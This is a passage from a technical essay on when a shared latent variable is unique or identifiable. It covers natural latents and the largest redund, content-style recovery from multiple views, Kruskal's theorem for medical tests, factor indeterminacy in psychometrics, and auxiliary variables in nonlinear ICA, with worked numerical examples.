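The theorem also proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide one. If Bob's latent is X1, the function that recovers Alice's concept is f1, so translating from his latent is exactly as hard as recognising the concept in the raw observations. If his latent is an enormous collection of unlabelled numbers, the function may depend on all of them. Wentworth and Lorell propose that agents could communicate using words for natural latents, but acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which latent each word refers to and which parts of the world that latent is over.

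They see a similar use in science. Suppose a theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and one of its concepts is a natural latent over them. Any later theory that makes the same predictions, and whose latents explain all the dependence between those parts, must contain that concept in some form. A scientist could in principle check whether the concept is a natural latent without knowing anything about the later theory.

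### When does a natural latent exist?

All of this assumes that Alice has a natural latent, and many distributions have none. If Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), the two observables obey a deterministic constraint, and mediation requires them to be independent given the shared value. Conversely, if two observables obey such a constraint and are independent given the shared value, that value is a natural latent. In the box of dice, the constraint is that both rolls come from the same range of six numbers.

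Any natural latent must be the largest redund, so we can check whether one exists by finding the largest redund and testing whether it mediates. To find it, we draw a dot for each value of X1 and a dot for each value of X2, and join two dots if the values can occur together. A redund must take the same value at both ends of every line, so it must be constant throughout each connected piece of the graph. The label of the piece is itself a redund, so it is the largest. Chitambar, Fortescue and Hsieh (2015), in *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information*, prove that every pair of variables with finitely many values has such a largest common function, unique up to relabelling. So in the exact finite case a largest redund always exists, though it may be a constant, and there is no natural latent only when that redund fails to mediate.

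Call this redund K. *Efficient Coding for Multi-source Networks using Gács-Körner Common Information* (2016) gives a decomposition that turns the check into arithmetic:

I(X1; X2) = H(K) + I(X1; X2 | K).

K is a natural latent exactly when its entropy equals the mutual information between the observables. For the dice, both are 2 bits.

A small change can break the equality. Suppose we repaint the 7 on the second die as a 6. A roll of 6 could now come from either the first die or the second, so the first two pieces of the graph join up. K still separates the third and fourth dice from each other and from the first two, but it no longer separates the first from the second. Its entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.5, while the mutual information falls only to about 1.85 bits, which leaves 0.35 bits of dependence that K doesn't explain. An exact natural latent no longer exists, although a person who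 sees one roll will still know which die it was 11 times out of 12.

*A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) uses a criterion that involves only four probabilities at a time. For any two values of X1 and any two values of X2, the probabilities of the four combinations can be written in a square. An exact natural latent exists only if no such square has exactly three positive entries and every square with four positive entries has equal products along its two diagonals. The repainted dice fail on the square with 1 and 6 for the first roll and 6 and 8 for the second, because a 1 can't be followed by an 8 but the other three combinations are possible. The bag of two coins from the first section also fails, because its square has 0.41 twice on one diagonal and 0.09 twice on the other, and 0.41² does not equal 0.09².

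If every combination of values is possible, the whole graph is connected and K is a constant. The observables then have an exact natural latent only if they are independent, and that latent carries no information. A small amount of noise can therefore eliminate an informative exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers a fair bit and a copy of it. If the copy is perfect, the bit is a natural latent with an entropy of 1 bit. If we replace the copy with a random bit 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the largest redund becomes a constant. The essay concludes that the theory has to be one of approximation, which seems right because almost any real measurement has some noise.

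The same is true of normally distributed observables, even without added noise. Suppose X1 and X2 are jointly normal with correlation ρ, where 0 < |ρ| < 1. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* uses a 1975 result by Hans Witsenhausen, which implies that a function of X1 and a function of X2 can't have a correlation stronger than |ρ|. An exact redund that varied would give a function of X1 and a function of X2 that always agree, so their correlation would be 1. The only exact redund is therefore a constant, which doesn't mediate. For example, two exam marks with this joint distribution have no exact natural latent, even if they are strongly correlated.

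The information theorist Aaron Wyner asked in 1975 how little information about the observables a mediator can carry. This minimum is never less than their mutual information, while H(K), the entropy of the largest redund, is never more. For the two flips from the bag of coins, H(K) is 0 bits and the mutual information is 0.32 bits, while the mediator that carries the least information, the identity of the coin, carries 0.74 bits about the flips. Fully explaining the dependence therefore takes more than twice as much information as the flips share. An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) notes that H(K) and Wyner's minimum each equal the mutual information under the same condition, that K mediates, so if either equals it, both do.

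Collecting more independent pairs doesn't get around this, as Péter Gács and János Körner showed in 1973. Suppose one person records a long sequence of values of X1, another records the matching values of X2, and each computes something from their own record. They want their results to agree, up to an uncertainty that is negligible per pair. As Csirmaz explains, the most information they can extract in common is H(K) per pair. If someone draws a new coin from the bag for every pair of flips, that rate is zero, however long the records get. This result doesn't apply to the batches of 1,000 flips because every flip in a batch comes from the same coin, so longer batches give more information about its bias.

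Csirmaz's proof also implies that, if X1 and X2 have finitely many values and no exact natural latent, no choice of latent comes arbitrarily close to being one. A natural latent Λ makes three quantities zero: the dependence between X1 and X2 that Λ leaves unexplained, I(X1; X2 | Λ), and the information each observable gives about Λ beyond what the other gives, I(X1; Λ | X2) and I(X2; Λ | X1). When X1 and X2 have finitely many values, a bounded number of values for Λ is enough to achieve every possible combination of the three. The set of achievable combinations is therefore closed, so if it doesn't contain zero, it stays some positive distance away. The redundancy errors H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) are at least as large as the corresponding mutual informations, so the same lower bound applies to them. The minimum can still be small. For the repainted dice, the minimum total error is at most a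 sixth of a bit, because the identity of the die still mediates exactly and each roll leaves only a twelfth of a bit of uncertainty about it.

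## What do several views of the same thing identify?

The two rolls of the repainted dice have a largest redund, but it doesn't mediate between them. Researchers in causal representation learning have shown how to recover a latent of this kind, which they call content, from several observations of the same thing.

Suppose two people photograph the same vase on the same afternoon. The vase's height and width affect both pictures, while each picture also depends on its own lighting and camera angle. Each picture is a view. The latents that affect every view are the content, C, and the other latents that affect view k are its style, S_k. The model is

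X_k = f_k(C, S_k),

where f_k is the mixing function for view k. The views can be of different kinds, such as a photograph and a caption. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, give the example of a patient whose X-ray shows a broken bone, whose MRI scan shows the damage to nearby tissue and whose blood sample shows an infection. A latent that affects only the blood sample counts as style, even though a doctor may care about it more than anything the tests have in common.

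Yao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the content as a block. Each mixing function must be smooth, have a smooth inverse and add no noise, so that a view exactly determines its own content and style. The latents must be continuous, with a smooth joint density that is positive almost everywhere. This makes every combination of content and style possible, though some may be rare. The latents may still depend on one another, so taller vases could tend to stand in darker rooms. The learner must also know how many content variables there are.

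For each view, the learner trains an encoder g_k, a smooth function that turns the view into as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content variables. The encoders together minimise

L = Σ_{k<k′} E‖g_k(X_k) − g_k′(X_k′)‖ − Σ_k H(g_k(X_k)).

The first sum is the average distance between the outputs for different views of the same thing, so minimising it aligns those outputs. In the second sum, H is differential entropy, −∫ p log p, the continuous counterpart of entropy, which can be negative. For outputs between 0 and 1, it is at most zero, and equals zero only if the outputs are spread uniformly over all combinations of values. The theorem is that any encoders that minimise L give g_k(X_k) = h_k(C), where h_k is smooth and invertible.

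### Why alignment and entropy are enough

The proof first shows that L can reach zero, its lowest possible value. An encoder can achieve this by inverting f_k, discarding the style and applying the Darmois construction to the content, which makes the outputs uniform and equal across views. This construction produced false latents earlier because it can mix the true ones together, but the mixing doesn't matter here because the theorem identifies only the content block as a whole. Any encoders that minimise L must also reach zero, so their outputs must agree perfectly and be uniform.

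If the two encoders agree perfectly, their outputs can't depend on style. Suppose the encoder for the first picture responded to that picture's lighting. If we change the lighting slightly and leave everything else alone, the first output changes and the second doesn't, so the two can't agree both before and after. Because the functions are smooth, the disagreement extends over a small region of latent values. That region has positive probability because the density is positive, so the average distance between the outputs is above zero.

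Alignment alone would also allow encoders that always output the same number, or that output the vase's height twice and ignore its width. The entropy term rules these out because in both cases the outputs cover zero area of the square, so their differential entropy is minus infinity. A subtler failure is an encoder that folds the content, giving two values the same output. If c is uniform between 0 and 1, then |2c − 1| is also uniform, even though 0.3 and 0.7 give the same output. The encoders must be smooth, which excludes this function because it has a corner at c = 0.5. A smooth fold such as (2c − 1)² is flat where it turns, so its outputs concentrate near zero and are not uniform. For the general case, Yao and colleagues rely on a proposition that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2021.

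The encoders also need the right number of outputs. With too few, they can align perfectly while encoding only part of the content. If there are too many, the content can't fill the output space, so the encoders can increase their entropy by including some style, which makes their alignment imperfect.

### From independent sources to shared blocks

Earlier work on several views assumed independent latents and aimed to recover each one separately. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, compare the task to deciphering a Rosetta Stone that has only two texts, both in unknown languages. In their model, noise corrupts each latent separately before they are mixed. They use contrastive learning, which trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of views from mismatched ones. The classifier can do this only by using what matching views have in common.

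If one of the views is noiseless, the classifier recovers every source component-wise. The other view must be noisy, because the proof requires its distribution to vary with the source in a sufficiently rich way. Additive normal noise doesn't meet this requirement when there are two or more sources, since the second derivative of its log density is constant. If both views are noisy, the learner can undo the mixing but recovers each source only together with its noise.

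The sources in this model mediate between the views because the two views' noise is independent. But a noisy view doesn't determine the sources, so they don't satisfy redundancy. The content and style model guarantees redundancy instead.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, removed the noise and let the shared latents differ from pair to pair. Two pictures differ in exactly k of several independent factors, and the learner knows k but not which factors changed. Suppose there are three factors and one changes each time. Some pairs share factors 1 and 2, while others share factors 1 and 3. The learner can isolate factor 1 because it is the only one in both sets. If the learner can isolate every factor this way, the theorem gives component-wise recovery.

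Without labels, there was no reliable way to pick out the good models among the 12,000 described earlier. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 15,000 models on pairs of pictures and found that they could reliably learn disentangled representations without using labels to choose among the models. Their algorithms estimated k from the data.

Julius von Kügelgen, Yash Sharma and colleagues dropped the assumption of independent latents in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They wanted to explain the success of data augmentation, in which a researcher makes a second view by cropping, rotating or recolouring a picture. Both views have the same mixing function, and the second view's style is a randomly altered version of the first's. Every style variable must have some chance of changing. The latents can depend on one another, and style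 can depend causally on content, but the conclusion is weaker because only the content block is identified. They connected the theory with practice through InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive objective that approaches the combination of alignment and entropy in L as the number of mismatched examples grows.

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) gave each view its own mixing function and added latents that affect only one kind of data, such as the phrasing of a caption. Yao and colleagues then extended the result to any number of views, each of which may depend on only some of the latents.

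None of these block theorems recovers the style. Yao and colleagues show that the style can be recovered as a second block if it is independent of the content. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* replaces statistical independence with the geometric condition that small changes in content and in style move the observation in perpendicular directions. Its result applies to collections that share content variables but aren't matched item by item.

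### A test with known latents

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data with five content and five style variables, all normally distributed. They used a randomly initialised three-layer neural network as the mixing function. To make the second view, they added normally distributed noise to each style variable with a fixed probability. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE and used a flexible regression to predict the true latents from its outputs. In the table, R² is the share of a latent's variance that the regression explains, averaged over three runs.

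| Chance that a style variable changes | Dependence among the latents | R² for content | R² for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | As above, and style also depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder captured nearly all the content every time. When style depends on content, even a perfect record of the content would predict much of the style, so the 0.80 in the last row need not mean that the encoder failed to remove style. In a similar simulation with four views, Yao and colleagues found that the true content alone predicted the four style variables with R² values of 0.32, 0.65, 0.58 and 0.71, and the learned representation gave very similar values. The 0.37 in the third row needs a different explanation, because there the style doesn't depend on the content. Daunhawer and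 colleagues suggest that correlated content variables effectively take up fewer dimensions, which leaves room in the outputs for style.

Simulated data of this kind satisfy the theorem's assumptions almost by construction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained encoders on rendered pictures of objects from seven classes, such as hares and teapots, and the results depended heavily on how they made the views. When they used only small crops, a classifier given the encoder's outputs named the right class 14% of the time, no better than guessing, while the outputs predicted the background colour perfectly. When they also distorted the colours, the classifier was always right and the outputs barely predicted the background colour.

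Background colour survives cropping, so it is content when cropping is the only change. The object's class should be content too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' encoders preserved it when the researchers changed the latents directly and used the existing picture whose latents were closest to the new values, but less well when they cropped pictures. The researchers attribute the difference to pixel-level edits, which can change several latents at once or introduce variation that the model doesn't include. Whoever designs the views therefore helps decide what counts as content, and may not know exactly what they have chosen.

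### Content is the largest redund

The match between content and redundancy follows from the two sets of definitions, but it is not a theorem from either literature. If there are two views, X1 and X2, each one determines the content C because its mixing function has an inverse, so content is a redund.

Let R be any other redund, so that R = r1(X1) = r2(X2) with probability 1. If we fix the content, r1(X1) can vary only with the first style and r2(X2) only with the second. Every combination of styles is still possible, so we can change the first style while holding the second fixed. This leaves r2(X2) unchanged, and r1(X1) must equal it, so r1(X1) can't change either. R is therefore constant once the content is fixed, so every redund is a function of the content, and the content is the largest redund.

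This depends on the positive density. If the lighting were always identical in the two pictures, each picture would reveal it, so the lighting would also be a redund and would count as content in the model.

This argument also gives uniqueness without referring to encoders. The largest redund depends only on the joint distribution of the views. If two models of this kind fit the same data, the content of each is the largest redund, so the content of either model determines the content of the other. Both must have the same number of content variables, because a smooth function with a smooth inverse can't change the number of dimensions. The learner in the theorem needs that number only to set how many outputs the encoders have. Yao and colleagues prove a second theorem that doesn't require it. The objective in that theorem rewards encoders for sharing as many variables as possible, which they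 concede is hard to optimise in practice.

The objective L also resembles a method from the theory of natural latents. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* proves that the redund with the greatest entropy determines every other redund. If Z has the greatest entropy and Y is another redund, the pair (Z, Y) is also a redund. The pair can't have more entropy than Z, so Y must be a function of Z. The alignment term in L makes the encoders' output a redund, and the entropy term selects the one with the greatest entropy. But the ordinary entropy of a continuous variable is infinite, so this proof doesn't apply directly. Yao and colleagues use differential entropy instead, and for this they need smooth encoders with a fixed number of outputs.

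### When the styles are correlated

Mediation is a further condition. Once the content is fixed, each view is an invertible function of its own style, so

I(X1; X2 | C) = I(S1; S2 | C).

Content therefore mediates exactly when the styles are independent given the content, which the theorem doesn't assume. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that some other analyses of learning from two views assume the views are approximately independent given the content, and that this assumption is false in the setting von Kügelgen and colleagues study.

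Data augmentation makes the failure hard to avoid, because the second style is an altered copy of the first. In three of the four simulations in the table, each continuous style variable kept exactly the same value in a quarter of the pairs. This makes the mutual information between its two values infinite, so the mediation error was infinite too. The encoder still recovered the content with an R² of at least 0.98.

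A simpler version of the vase example gives a finite error. Let the content be the vase's height, and let the only style variable in each picture be its brightness. The two brightnesses are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, because the same clouds affected both pictures, and they are independent of the height. The mediation error is

I(S1; S2 | C) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.2 bits.

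If the first picture's brightness is 1.5, we should expect about 1.35 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Without the first picture, we would expect 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Knowing the vase's height makes no difference to either prediction.

The joint density is still positive everywhere, so if the mixing functions are smooth and invertible, the theorem applies and the height is block-identified. Training doesn't favour the correlated brightness over the height, because the brightness differs between the two pictures. If each encoder output the percentile of its picture's brightness, the outputs would be uniform and the entropy term would be optimal, but the two percentiles would differ by 0.10 on average, so L would be 0.10. Encoders that output the percentile of the height bring L to zero. With a correlation of 0.99, the average difference between the brightness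 percentiles would be only 0.03. Any difference is enough to rule out brightness under the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In practice, a small difference would make it easier to mistake brightness for content.

Daunhawer and colleagues observed something similar with pictures and captions. The object's shape and position were content. Its colour was only loosely shared, because the caption used the nearest colour name from a random palette. The encoders needed at least three or four outputs to capture shape and position well. With more outputs they also captured colour, partly because it depended on position and partly because they had spare capacity. They mostly discarded latents that affected only the picture, such as the object's rotation.

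The vase's height is a redund, so by the theorem in the previous section, every mediator still determines it. If Bob's latents explain all the dependence between the pictures, the height can be computed from them, whatever else they contain. But Alice can't use the height as her only latent. In her model, the pictures would be independent given the height, so its predictions would be worse than Bob's by an average of 1.2 bits per pair.

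To match the data, Alice must add something about the light. She could add the brightness of the first picture or the second. She could also add the cloud cover W, if each brightness is √0.9 W plus independent noise with variance 0.1. Any one of these, together with the height, mediates between the pictures, but none of the resulting latents determines another.

This example has no smallest mediator. Each picture is a mediator, so a smallest mediator would have to be a function of X1 and also of X2. That would make it a redund, and hence a function of the height, but the height can't explain the correlated brightness. By the same argument, only the height and functions of it are certain to appear in every mediator. Two particular models may share more, as when Alice and Bob both represent cloud cover, but the height doesn't determine cloud cover, and Alice has no guarantee that Bob's model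 includes it.

Some researchers do assume enough to restore mediation. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) allows shared latents to influence latents specific to one kind of data, but rules out influence in the other direction and any causal link between latents specific to different kinds. With two views and no other hidden causes, the styles are independent given the content, so the content is a natural latent. The vase pictures don't fit this model. Adding cloud cover to the content would account for the correlation, but then each picture would have to determine the cloud cover exactly, and a picture's brightness gives only a noisy estimate of it.

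## Can mediation without redundancy make a latent unique?

In the vase example, Alice could complete her latent with either picture's brightness or with the cloud cover, and the pictures gave her no reason to prefer one. Any two observables without a natural latent leave this kind of choice open. X1 and X2 themselves, the trivial mediators from the translation theorem, are always options. Statisticians can exclude them by observing more variables and limiting the number of values the latent can take.

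Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients. Test 1 detects 90% of cases and test 2 detects 80%, and each gives a false positive for 10% of healthy patients. The tests err independently, so the disease mediates between the results. But the same results also fit a model in which test 1 is always right, and another in which test 2 is always right.

| Latent | Share of patients who have it | Positive on test 1, with and without it | Positive on test 2, with and without it |
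|---|---|---|---|
| The disease | 20% | 90% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
| A positive result on test 1 | 26% | 100% and 0% | 58% and 12% |
| A positive result on test 2 | 24% | 63% and 14% | 100% and 0% |

In all three models, 15.2% of patients are positive on both tests, 10.8% only on test 1 and 8.8% only on test 2. Limiting the latent to two states doesn't make it unique, because each of these latents already has two. Infinitely many other two-state models fit as well, because such a model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two rates for each test) and the results give only three independent numbers. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, connect the problem to the fact that a matrix has many factorisations.

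### A third test

If we add a third test that detects 70% of cases, again with 10% false positives and independent errors, the trivial mediators no longer work. Among patients who are positive on test 1, tests 2 and 3 are both positive 39% of the time, compared with 30% if they were independent, so the result of test 1 doesn't explain why the other two agree.

The three tests together determine all the parameters. Let π be the prevalence, and let d1 be the difference between test 1's detection rate and its false-positive rate, with d2 and d3 defined likewise. If we score a positive result as 1 and a negative one as 0, the covariance between tests 1 and 2 is

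c12 = π(1 − π) d1 d2,

and the other pairs follow the same pattern. The average product of all three results' deviations from their means is

t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) d1 d2 d3.

We can observe c12, c13, c23 and t, and combine them so that the tests' properties cancel:

t² / (c12 c13 c23) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)).

For these tests the ratio is 2.25, which gives a prevalence of either 20% or 80%. The 80% solution is the same model with the states' names swapped, so the latent is health and the tests are usually negative when it is present. If we take 20%, then c12 c13 / c23 = π(1 − π) d1² = 0.1024, so d1 is 0.8. Test 1 is positive for 26% of patients, so its false-positive rate is 0.26 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 10%. We can find the other tests' rates in the same way, without checking any result against a patient's true condition.

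### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal proved a general theorem of this kind in the 1970s. The theorem uses a table for each observable, with one row for each state of the latent, giving the observable's distribution in that state. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If two rows are identical, the Kruskal rank is therefore 1, however varied the other rows are.

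Suppose a latent has k states, all with positive probability, and three observables are independent given it. As Allman and colleagues state the theorem, the model's parameters are unique up to renaming the states if

r1 + r2 + r3 ≥ 2k + 2.

The three medical tests just satisfy this, because each has a rank of 2 and the sum must be at least 6. If the third test were equally likely to be positive in the sick and the healthy, its rank would be 1 and the sum only 5. The guarantee would rightly no longer apply, since only two of the tests would be informative.

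More states require more observables. Allman and colleagues combine observables into three groups and treat each group as one observable with many values. For example, a disease with four states needs five yes-or-no tests, split into groups of two, two and one. The groups have four, four and two possible results, and for almost all parameter values these numbers are also their Kruskal ranks, which add up to the required 10. In general, 2⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1 such tests are enough for k states, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 21 tests are enough for 1,000 states.

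The words "almost all" allow for exceptions that occupy zero volume in the space of parameters. For instance, if two strains of a disease gave identical results on every test, the data would determine only their combined prevalence. Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of observed probabilities cannot replace the theorem, because a model can have fewer unknowns than observed probabilities and still not be identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Leo Goodman, in which a latent has three states and four yes-or-no observables. The model has 14 unknowns and the observations supply 15 independent numbers, yet infinitely many parameter values typically fit the same data.

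### Rivals with more states

Kruskal's theorem assumes that we know the number of states. Without that assumption, trivial mediators are possible again. For example, the results of tests 1 and 2 together form a latent with four states. Given this latent, all three tests are independent, because only the third result can still vary. If Bob uses it, he can't recover Alice's latent, because knowing the first two results still leaves 0.24 of the disease's 0.72 bits of entropy.

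Alice's model is simpler, since two states are the fewest that can fit these data, but Bob is free to use more. The natural latent theorem doesn't limit his number of states, so its guarantee must hold for models like his, which is why it requires redundancy. The disease is far from redundant: test 1 leaves 0.36 bits of uncertainty about it, and test 2 leaves 0.45. The theorem's bound on the uncertainty about the disease that remains given a mediator is the sum of these, 0.81 bits. This is more than the entropy of the disease, so the bound is uninformative.

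The two theorems therefore suit different situations. A researcher who has good reason to think a condition is either present or absent can use Kruskal's theorem with very noisy tests. Someone looking for the same condition in a large neural network would seldom know how many states the network's latents have.

### Known error rates, unknown patients

Even when Kruskal's theorem applies, knowing the model's parameters doesn't determine which patients are ill, just as it didn't determine the latent's value in a single draw in the bag of coins example. A patient who is positive on tests 1 and 2 but negative on test 3 has a 6 in 7 chance of having the disease, and one who is positive only on test 1 has a 1 in 7 chance. On average, 0.18 bits of uncertainty about whether a patient has the disease remain after all three results.

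This matters when two agents compare their latents. Suppose Alice and Bob both use two-state latents with exactly the right prevalence and error rates. Each model implies that one in seven of the patients who are positive only on test 1 is ill, but Alice's latent could mark one seventh of them as ill and Bob's a different seventh. Across all test results, their latents could disagree about as many as 8.4% of patients while fitting the tests equally well. The three tests can't settle which patients are ill, but further evidence can if the disease is an infection that a laboratory can detect directly.

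### Factors that the indicators don't determine

Factor analysis has the same problem with continuous variables, and psychologists have argued about it for nearly a century. The psychologist Charles Spearman founded the method in 1904 in order to measure general intelligence from several tests of ability. His common factor is a mediator between the tests, or indicators. In the simplest case, each indicator is

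Xj = aF + Ej,

where F is the factor, the noise terms Ej are independent of it and of one another, and all of these variables are normally distributed. F and the indicators have a variance of 1, so the loading a is the correlation between the factor and each indicator.

A single factor cannot be rotated, and three indicators are enough to determine its loadings up to sign. If the loadings are all 0.7, each pair of indicators has a correlation of 0.49, and the formula that isolated d1² in the medical example gives 0.49 × 0.49 / 0.49 = 0.49, which is the square of the first loading. As with the tests, two indicators would not be enough.

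The values of the factor remain undetermined, however. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, sets out the construction that shows this. Let F̂ be the best prediction of the factor from the indicators, and let ρ² be the share of the factor's variance that it predicts. Take any standard normal variable s that is independent of the indicators, which could be a random number from a computer, and define

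F′ = F̂ + √(1 − ρ²) s and F″ = F̂ − √(1 − ρ²) s.

Both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.7 with every indicator, just as the original factor does. When we subtract 0.7F′ from two indicators, the covariance between the remainders is 0.49 − 0.49 − 0.49 + 0.49 = 0, so F′ is also a mediator. The same holds for F″. The correlation between the two is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1,

and no two valid factors can have a lower one. If ρ² is 0.5, two equally valid factors can be completely uncorrelated, even though each has a correlation of 0.71 with the best prediction.

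For a pupil who scores one standard deviation above average on three indicators with loadings of 0.7, the best prediction of the factor is 1.06. If s is 1, F′ is 1.57 and F″ is 0.55, so the pupil is outstanding on one factor and slightly above average on the other. With p indicators of equal loading a, ρ² = pa² / (1 − a² + pa²). The table uses loadings of 0.7.

| Indicators | Predictable share of the factor's variance, ρ² | Minimum correlation between valid factors | Pupils whom those two factors place on opposite sides of the average |
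|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 20% |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 300 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 4% |

These figures assume that we know the loadings exactly. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, stresses that the indeterminacy doesn't come from sampling error. Testing more pupils therefore won't reduce it, but adding indicators will.

Adding indicators works because groups of them come close to satisfying redundancy. If X1 and X2 are single indicators, X2 leaves 0.88 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether X1 is above average. If they are groups of 15 indicators, the second group leaves 0.37 bits of uncertainty about whether the first group's total is above average. With groups of 150, it leaves 0.12 bits. By the natural latent theorem, any mediator between the groups, however many states it has, leaves at most as much uncertainty about the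 answer as the second group does. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same step for 1,000 rolls of a biased die, because two groups of 500 rolls should give a much better bound than 1,000 separate observables. Grouping the medical tests for Kruskal's theorem served a different purpose, since it raised their ranks without requiring any group to determine the disease.

### Does the indeterminacy matter?

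The dispute began when Edwin Wilson reviewed Spearman's 1927 book *The Abilities of Man* and pointed out that many different variables could serve as general intelligence. By the 1930s, as Peeters recounts, Henry Piaggio had shown that the arbitrary part of the factor vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity, but the dispute continued.

Many researchers want only the loadings and never calculate factor scores, so they may see no reason to care. Peeters replies that they still use the loadings to decide what a factor means. A researcher who sees high loadings on vocabulary and reading might call the factor verbal ability, but the same loadings are compatible with factors that rank people very differently.

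In the 1980s, the statistician David Bartholomew argued that indeterminacy is just uncertainty about a random variable. The pupil with three good marks has a factor score with a mean of 1.06 and a standard deviation of 0.51, and on this view there is nothing more to explain. Maraun (1996), in *Metaphor Taken as Math*, compared this interpretation with the one based on constructing rival factors and favored the second. Peeters agrees that researchers should report the uncertainty, but objects that the best prediction doesn't behave like the factor. With three indicators, the prediction has a variance of 0.74, while the factor has a variance of 1.

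Bartholomew's answer seems sufficient if everyone already means the same factor and only wants to know a pupil's score. But Alice and Bob need to know whether they mean the same factor, and his answer doesn't establish that. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) also treats indeterminacy as uncertainty, but concludes that it blurs the link between a factor and the concept it is supposed to represent.

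Another defence is that the indicators in a study are a sample from an infinite domain of indicators that together would determine the factor completely. Steiger calls this circular, because its proponents don't explain how to define the domain except as the indicators that share the factor. Steiger also argues that a series of ever larger studies doesn't solve the problem, since at any time the factor is only as determinate as the largest study makes it.

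Peeters relies on the same limit but considers data sets with hundreds or thousands of measured variables, such as high-resolution images. Steiger's objection is weaker there, because the extra indicators exist and researchers can check whether the model fits them. Peeters proves that the indeterminacy vanishes if and only if the number of indicators grows without limit, provided that each factor keeps a fixed share of them and their loadings, relative to the noise, don't shrink towards zero. Peeters also accepts that the factor model may not suit traditional behavioural surveys, which have far fewer indicators.

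We can also avoid the indeterminacy by using only weighted sums of the indicators as latents. Steiger calls these components. Anyone with the data can calculate a component exactly, but it generally fails to mediate. If we use the average of the three marks as the latent, the remainders always add up to zero, so any two of them have a correlation of −0.5. With 30 marks that correlation shrinks to −0.03, but the average still can't make all the marks independent, because the average and 29 of the marks determine the last one.

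## How do auxiliary variables separate individual latents?

A natural latent is unique up to relabelling, but relabelling can mix its parts. For example, the natural latent over the two newspapers that both report the tosses of two fair coins is the pair of results. Alice may record how each coin landed, while Bob records how the first coin landed and whether the two match. Each can work out the other's pair, so by Wentworth and Lorell's standard they have the same latent. But Bob has no separate variable for the second coin. We can't reject his version for having dependent parts, because with fair coins the first result doesn't help to predict whether the two match.

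Recovery up to permutation and scaling is a stronger requirement than recovery up to relabelling, because each recovered variable may depend on only one true latent. Component-wise recovery also forbids mixing. The false latents of nonlinear independent component analysis are invertible functions of the whole true latent vector, so they are correct up to relabelling but not up to permutation and scaling.

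Data from a second situation can separate the coins. Suppose that on Sundays people toss two bent coins, each of which lands heads 70% of the time. The coins are still independent, but they match 70% of the time when the first lands heads and only 30% of the time when it lands tails. Bob's two variables are therefore dependent on Sundays, while Alice's are independent every day. Both coins have to change, because if only the second were bent, someone could still describe the tosses by the second coin and whether the two match, and those variables would be independent every day.

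### Independence under every condition

The day of the week is an auxiliary variable, u, in this example. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner assume that the latents are independent of one another given u:

log p(z | u) = q1(z1, u) + … + qn(zn, u).

The mixing function must stay the same for every value of u, while the latents' distributions must change with u. The variable u could be the time segment of a recording, the previous observation in a series, the sound that accompanies a picture, or a class label, possibly supplied by a person. The latents may be dependent overall. For example, if two buses both run less often at weekends, the waits for them are correlated across the week even if they are independent on any given day.

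Normal latents show how u can fix the axes. In one school, let pupils' verbal and numerical abilities, z1 and z2, be independent standard normal variables, as in the earlier exam example. We can rotate them by any angle θ,

z1′ = z1 cos θ + z2 sin θ, z2′ = z2 cos θ − z1 sin θ,

and the new pair is also independent. Now add a second school that sets the same exams, where verbal ability still has a variance of 1 but numerical ability has a variance of 4. There the rotated pair has a covariance of 4 sin θ cos θ − sin θ cos θ = 3 sin θ cos θ. At 45° this is 1.5, which is a correlation of 0.6. It is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90°, and such turns merely swap the abilities or flip their signs.

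This calculation excludes only linear rotations. When the mixing is nonlinear, we also have to exclude every other invertible function of the latents, and a change in u can easily fail to do so.

For the traveller who waits for two buses in turn, the true latents are the two waits, and the false ones from the Darmois construction are the total wait and the second bus's share of it. Both waits are exponentially distributed, with mean 1 on weekdays and mean 2 at weekends. The total and the share are independent on both kinds of day, so a u that only distinguishes weekdays from weekends doesn't exclude the false latents. If u also marks days with roadworks on the second route, when the first wait has mean 1 and the second has mean 2, we can reject the false latents because the share then depends on the total. On those days, the second bus accounts for 54% of the wait on average when the total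 is 1, and 81% when the total is 10.

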